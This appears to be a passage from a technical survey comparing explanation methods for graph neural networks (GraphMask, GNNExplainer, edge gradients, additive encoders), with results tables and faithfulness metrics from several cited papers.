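| GraphMask, fitted to each star separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
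| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, trained on many stars | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Integrated gradients, which averages gradients as the edges go from absent to full strength, did well but not perfectly. The size of its scores depended on the number of edges in the star, so no single threshold worked for every star.

GraphMask also dropped most messages in two real language models. One answers questions by connecting mentions of entities across several documents. GraphMask dropped 73% of its edges, which lowered accuracy by only 0.4%. The other labels the roles that words play in relation to a verb or noun, such as who did something and to whom, using a graph of the sentence's grammar. GraphMask dropped 96% of the messages in the version with a recurrent text encoder and 84% in the version without one. The F1 score fell by less than 1% in both cases.

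In the question-answering model, the methods gave different results for which layer mattered. GNNExplainer assigned only 4.3% of its importance to the first of the three layers, and GraphMask, when fitted to each case separately, kept 0.4% of its edges there. But removing the first layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer. GraphMask trained on many examples kept over half of its edges in the first layer, which fits this result much better.

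The remaining edges still didn't explain why the model chose its answer. They connected the question's entity to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases, but also to the average candidate in 69.2%. A user who saw only the path to the predicted answer could easily think it distinguished that answer from the other candidates.

The role-labelling model multiplies each message by a learned number between 0 and 1, much like an attention weight without the softmax. Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped the 42% of messages for which this number was more than one standard deviation below average. F1 fell by 16.1%, far more than it fell when GraphMask dropped most of the messages. Some of the difference may arise because GraphMask replaces dropped messages with vectors, which the simpler test did not do. Even so, many messages with low weights clearly mattered.

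GraphMask tests whether a constant can replace a message, which is slightly different from testing whether the message matters. In the star example, all blue messages are identical. If blue were the most common colour across the training graphs, GraphMask could keep the fewest edges by setting $b$ to the blue message and dropping every blue edge. The output would stay the same, even though the blue edges lower the score. GraphMask also doesn't show whether an edge it keeps supports or opposes the answer. As with graph stochastic attention, the pattern of kept edges could itself carry information about the answer.

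### Edge gradients

An edge gradient measures how quickly the output changes as an edge gets slightly stronger or weaker. Suppose we multiply the message $m$ on an edge by a number $\omega$ that is normally 1. By the chain rule, the score $S$ changes at the rate:

$$\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial \omega}\right|_{\omega=1} = g^{\top} m$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the message. This calculation is called gradient times input because it multiplies the message by the score's sensitivity to it. The gradient accounts for the attention weight and everything the network does afterwards. A single backward pass, the procedure used in training, gives the result for every edge.

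In the example, edge gradients are +1 for red edges, −1 for blue edges and 0 for grey edges, which match the true contributions exactly. If we instead weaken edges inside the softmax, so that the other edges gain weight, the gradients become 0.95, −1.05 and −0.15. The grey edges now count slightly against the answer because they take weight from the red and blue edges, whose combined effect is positive. A developer who uses gradients must therefore choose between deleting an edge and silencing its message, as in the removal tests of Di Mauro and colleagues.

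*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradients and removal give the same result in a linear network if an edge has a separate value in each layer. The two can differ if the edge has one value, $\omega$, for all layers. For example, say information crosses a two-way edge and returns, which contributes $\omega^2$ to the output. At $\omega = 1$, the gradient is 2, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 1.

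They also explain why GNNExplainer omits the blue edges. If strengthening an edge always raises the probability of the prediction, the best mask value is 1, and if it always lowers the probability, the best value is 0. GNNExplainer's masks therefore mostly reflect the sign of the gradient and not its size. They tested this with a network that decides whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match) with masks that keep every edge with a clearly positive gradient. When they ran GNNExplainer on the opposite answer, it kept the blue edges instead. Subtracting one answer's mask from the other's almost recovered the gradients.

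On real data, when edge strength was reduced from 1 to 0, the gradient changed sign for only a small share of edges in networks that classified single nodes, but for almost all edges in networks that classified whole graphs. The gradient at full strength can therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if an edge were removed.

Gradients also fail when several edges are each sufficient. Suppose a star has three red edges and no blue ones, but the network caps its score at 1. Slightly weakening any one red edge doesn't change the score, so all three gradients are 0. Removing one edge at a time gives the same misleading result. GNNExplainer and GraphMask change many edges together, so they can detect that at least one red edge is necessary.

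With more than two possible answers, the gradient of one answer's score may not show which edges counted against that answer. When He and colleagues added green as a third class, edges to blue and green neighbours no longer had negative gradients for "red", because the network could collect evidence for each colour separately. QA-GNN also scores its answer choices separately. To explain why it ranked "office building" above the runner-up, a developer would need the gradient of the difference between their scores.

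Another method scores whole paths by multiplying the derivatives along them. An algorithm from He and colleagues finds the highest-scoring path exactly and efficiently. On graphs where the task is to find the distance to an infected node, it recovered 99.07% of the correct paths, compared with 91.12% for an earlier approximation. It would be an appealing replacement for QA-GNN's attention traces, but it doesn't cover networks with skip connections, and every QA-GNN layer has one, which adds the node's old vector back to the new one.

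### Models that add up their evidence

A model that computes its output as a sum doesn't need a separate explanation method, because each term is an exact contribution. Graph Soft Counter, which adds up one number per edge, is an example. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, built a more flexible additive encoder for a system that retrieves part of a biomedical knowledge graph and passes it to a language model. Their encoder assigns each node $j$ the contribution:

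$$c_j = f(x_j)\sum_i \frac{1}{n_{ji}}\,\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ji}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the node's feature vector, $d_{ji}$ is its distance from node $i$, and $n_{ji}$ is the number of nodes at that same distance from $i$. The functions $f$ and $\rho$ are learned. The contributions $c_j$ sum to the graph's total, so a developer can see how much each node added or subtracted.

These contributions belong to nodes, not edges. The encoder uses edges only to calculate distances and ignores their relations. To solve the star task, it would need each edge's colour as a feature of the outer node. It could then give red, blue and grey nodes contributions in the ratio 1, −1 and 0. But removing an edge could change many distances at once, and the node contributions don't directly show that effect.

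The additive encoder was less accurate than the best alternative, by about 1 percentage point when the system retrieved small graphs and 5 points when it retrieved larger graphs covering several steps. With small graphs, the system's first answer was correct for 28.5% of questions using the additive encoder and 29.7% using the best standard encoder, a graph attention network. With larger graphs, the figures were 29.3% for the additive encoder, 28.2% for the graph attention network and 34.1% for the best alternative, a graph isomorphism network. The differences from the graph attention network are small enough to be noise, since Kor Sade and colleagues used one dataset and didn't report how much results varied between training runs.

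The exact contributions explain only the encoder's output. A language model with 8 billion parameters then produces the final answer from that output and the retrieved graph, which it receives as text. When Kor Sade and colleagues cut that text to the 25 nodes with the highest contributions, accuracy on the larger graphs fell from 29.3% to 21.2%. They attribute this to the loss of low-scoring nodes that connect important ones, though they examined only one question in detail. The cut may also have removed possible answers or other useful text. Either way, nodes that contributed little to the encoder's output still affected the system's accuracy.

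### Are the alternatives more faithful?

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, measure unfaithfulness by keeping only the parts of a graph that an explanation selects and comparing the network's output with its original output. They repeat this for slightly altered copies of the graph and average the differences:

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u' \in K} \big\| f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\|_2$$

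The set $K$ contains the original node $u$ and its altered copies, and $t$ applies the explanation $E_u$ to a graph. The star example shows why the copies matter. An explanation that keeps one red edge gives the same score as the full graph, 1, so it looks perfect. If we remove one of the other red edges, the full graph's score falls to 0, but the explanation's score stays at 1.

They prove that unfaithfulness can't exceed:

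$$\gamma\,\frac{1+|K|}{|K|}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the node's internal vector when the network loses the parts the explanation leaves out, and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the later layers can amplify that change. A version of this bound has been derived for GraphMask. The bound guarantees that an explanation is faithful if the omitted parts barely affect the node's vector, but it doesn't guarantee that any method will find such an explanation.

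Agarwal and colleagues compared nine methods, two of them random, on nine real datasets. Choosing edges at random gave the lowest unfaithfulness on most of the datasets. GraphMask had the lowest unfaithfulness of all nine methods on a graph of credit customers (0.012, compared with 0.020 for random edges) but the highest on a citation graph (0.586, compared with 0.431 for random edges).

Random edges can do well when many edges carry similar information or when the network hardly uses its edges, because almost any selection then preserves the output. The result may therefore reflect the measure and the datasets as much as the methods. Still, a low unfaithfulness score is impressive only if it is lower than the score for randomly selected edges.

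Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, ask whether an explanation predicts how the output changes when the graph changes. Let $F$ be the network's output, $p$ the output predicted by the explanation, and $\epsilon$ a random change to the edges $A$. Leaving out changes to node features, their measure is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\big(p(A) - p(A-\epsilon) - (F(A) - F(A-\epsilon))\big)^2\Big]$$

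For a method that returns a subgraph $A_s$, the predicted output is $F(A_s)$. Wang and colleagues prove that the explanation's unfaithfulness is at least the square of the average error in the predicted changes. A subgraph can therefore be faithful only if the network's average response to changes is the same around the subgraph as around the full graph. The lower bound can be zero, so some subgraph explanations may still be faithful.

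Their measurements on Cora, a citation network, show how much the results depend on the type of change. Lower numbers are better.

| Explanation | Small or moderate changes in edge strength | Random deletion of half the edges |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, low-scoring edges removed | 3.81 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer, all edges kept with their mask values | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gradients | 0.0007 | 0.38 |
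| Wang and colleagues' own method | 0.0004 | 0.06 |

Gradients predicted the effect of changing edge strengths very well but were much worse at predicting the effect of deleting edges. GNNExplainer did far better when it kept all edges with their mask values, so the edges it normally removes still affected the network's response. Wang and colleagues' method, which fits a simple model to the network's responses, has an advantage in this comparison because it directly minimises the error being measured.

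GNNExplainer was applied to networks at different stages of training, and it seemed to find the relevant edges even when a network performed badly. Such an explanation could look convincing because the graph contains a recognisable pattern, even if the network hasn't learned to use it.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods. Running times are from Wang and colleagues' tests on Cora, and the other entries under cost follow from how the methods work.

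| Method | What it measures | Shows sign? | Cost per decision | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | share of attention given to a message | no | none beyond the prediction | ignores the message's effect |
| GNNExplainer | which edges preserve or strengthen the prediction | no | many runs, about 0.5 seconds | omits opposing and redundant edges |
| GraphMask | which messages a constant can replace | no | low, after training once per model | can drop common messages that matter |
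| Edge gradient | effect of a slight change in strength | yes | one backward pass, about 0.01 seconds | can mispredict removal |
| Removing one edge | change in output without the edge | yes | one run per edge | misses redundant edges and may create an unfamiliar graph |
| Additive encoder | exact terms in the encoder's output | yes | none beyond the prediction | doesn't explain later parts of the system |

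Attention weights are still a reasonable place for a developer to start looking for ideas about what to test. They require no extra computation and can reveal obvious problems, such as a model that gives most of its attention to generic nodes like *place*. They are more informative in the original graph attention network, where GAtt's combined weights predicted the effect of weakening edges well on several node-classification datasets.

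For a rationale that users will see, a better check usually adds little work. A QA-GNN developer could calculate gradients for the difference between the top two choices, then remove the highest-ranked facts together and see whether the answer changes. Removing the same number of random facts would show whether the highest-ranked facts affect the answer more than others do.
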